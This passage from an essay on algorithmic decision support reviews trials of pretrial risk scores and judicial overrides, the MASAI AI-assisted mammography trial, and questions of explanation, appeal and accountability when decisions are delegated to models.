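The final report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all the cases and more than one decision-maker. It found that decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. But the score had no significant effect on new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

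Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score did not distinguish high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself may have changed few people's behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect algorithm could prevent little crime by deciding who must pay, though it could still spare people from unnecessary bail.

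*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests from a second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, where judges worked only from written files. Here the judges started out much harsher than the score. They released 18 percent of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the score and 24 percent when they did. Agreement with the score's recommendation rose from about 42 to 48 percent, almost the same increase as in Wisconsin.

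Whether the Utah advice improved decisions depends on how one weighs the outcomes. The more harm a reader attributes to cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. For many ways of weighing the outcomes, the data do not show whether the advice helped. The two trials also show that the same score can be harsher than the judges in one place and more lenient in another, so a court cannot rely on a comparison made elsewhere.

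### Which judges should override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. To see what the other 10 percent did differently, they trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decisions from the recorded facts, as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, so their departures from habit were mostly noise. The best judges did better than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that they were using information missing from the database.

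The two groups had similar experience, politics and demographics, but the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They more often set conditions such as drug treatment or counseling, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. In the survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The study covered 62 judges, so the best 10 percent were only about six people. A court could use judges' track records to decide whose overrides to accept, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

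Judges may also override a tool because they disagree with its purpose. Virginia introduced a risk assessment in 2003 to help keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but found no detectable improvement in public safety or incarceration rates. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that judges rejected 57 percent of the recommendations to divert an offender from prison and 27 percent of the recommendations against diversion.

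According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the Virginia judges' departures tended to favor offenders who were married or employed, while Black offenders got longer sentences. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer offenders would have been imprisoned, with slightly more reoffending. Legislators wanted roughly that tradeoff. The judges may have wanted something else, so their overrides were partly a disagreement about policy, which better predictions would not resolve.

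Advice can have larger effects when a decision is close. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes wrong.

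Some evidence also suggests that people and algorithms can do better together. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimates that workers assisted by an algorithm would outperform full automation in efficiency and equity. Notes from case discussions suggest that the algorithm led workers to focus on information the algorithm didn't have.

### AI-supported reading of mammograms

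The most encouraging trial of AI support is MASAI, a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with suspicious areas marked. Radiologists made the final decision in both groups.

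AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. The false alarm rate was 1.5 percent with AI and 1.4 percent without. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm.

The final results, published in January 2026, provide a better test. They include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse by this measure, and it may have been better.

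Standard practice in the trial already included a second opinion to reduce error, and AI support matched or beat it with far less work. The software also directed radiologists' attention to the riskiest images, whereas the bail score only added a recommendation to a decision the judge already had to make. Simply showing experts a prediction may achieve little in medicine too. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also received contextual information about the patient.

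### Do overrides bring the noise back?

Advocates of full delegation can reply that they would expect these disappointing results. Judges who may reject advice will reject it inconsistently, they argue, so only a system that nobody can override removes the noise. The federal guidelines support this argument, since differences between judges doubled once the guidelines became advisory. So does the finding that 90 percent of bail judges made matters worse with their overrides.

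But a decision-maker can remove most of the noise without giving up all control. Suppose the person with a bias of 2 and noise of 4 always averages her own estimate with that of a noise-free machine with a bias of 3. Her noise falls from 4 to 2, which removes three-quarters of the squared noise. If their biases are in the same direction, the combined bias is 2.5 and the mean squared error is 6.25 + 4, or 10.25. That is about half of her original 20, but slightly worse than the machine's 9. If their biases are in opposite directions, the combined bias is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 4.25, which is better than either alone.

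Real judges do not settle on a midpoint so reliably, and they cannot do so when the only choices are release and detention. An institution can still limit overrides without banning them, for example by requiring a written reason and a second judge's agreement, or by withdrawing the power from judges whose overrides consistently fail. Courts would have to test these rules, but they are stronger alternatives to full delegation than the unrestricted discretion in most of the studies.

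### Reasons, appeal and responsibility

A person who loses a case can normally ask why. A points-based score can provide a more exact explanation than many judges do, because it lists each fact and its weight. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but when researchers asked models the same legal question repeatedly, the models produced plausible arguments for opposite results. Human explanations are imperfect too. In the dice experiment, for example, most participants denied that the prosecutor's demand had mattered. But another lawyer can question a judge's stated reasons in a system built for that purpose, and a court would have to build an equivalent system for a model.

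A model is a poor reviewer of its own decisions, so a delegated system needs a different reviewer for appeals. If that reviewer is a person, some noise returns, but only in contested cases. It may also return unevenly, because people appeal decisions that hurt them but not mistakes in their favor. European data-protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal effects. Where it allows exceptions, it usually requires safeguards such as human review. Full delegation would remove that protection.

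Someone also has to answer for the decision. When the decision is fully delegated to a model, nobody has considered the particular defendant and accepted responsibility for jailing him. Officials can still be responsible for choosing the model and its threshold, and that choice may matter more than any single ruling.

Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee this either. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes US immigration officers who almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, perhaps because they lacked judges' independence. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing if they received warnings about its limits, but Chatziathanasiou cites an experiment in which such warnings had very little effect. When officials approve whatever the system recommends, the institution takes on most of the drawbacks of delegation while appearing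 to have kept a human decision-maker.

These drawbacks are more serious for some decisions than for others. A business that dislikes an automated insurance quote can ask another insurer, but a defendant cannot choose another court, so his main protection against a mistake is being given reasons and being able to appeal.
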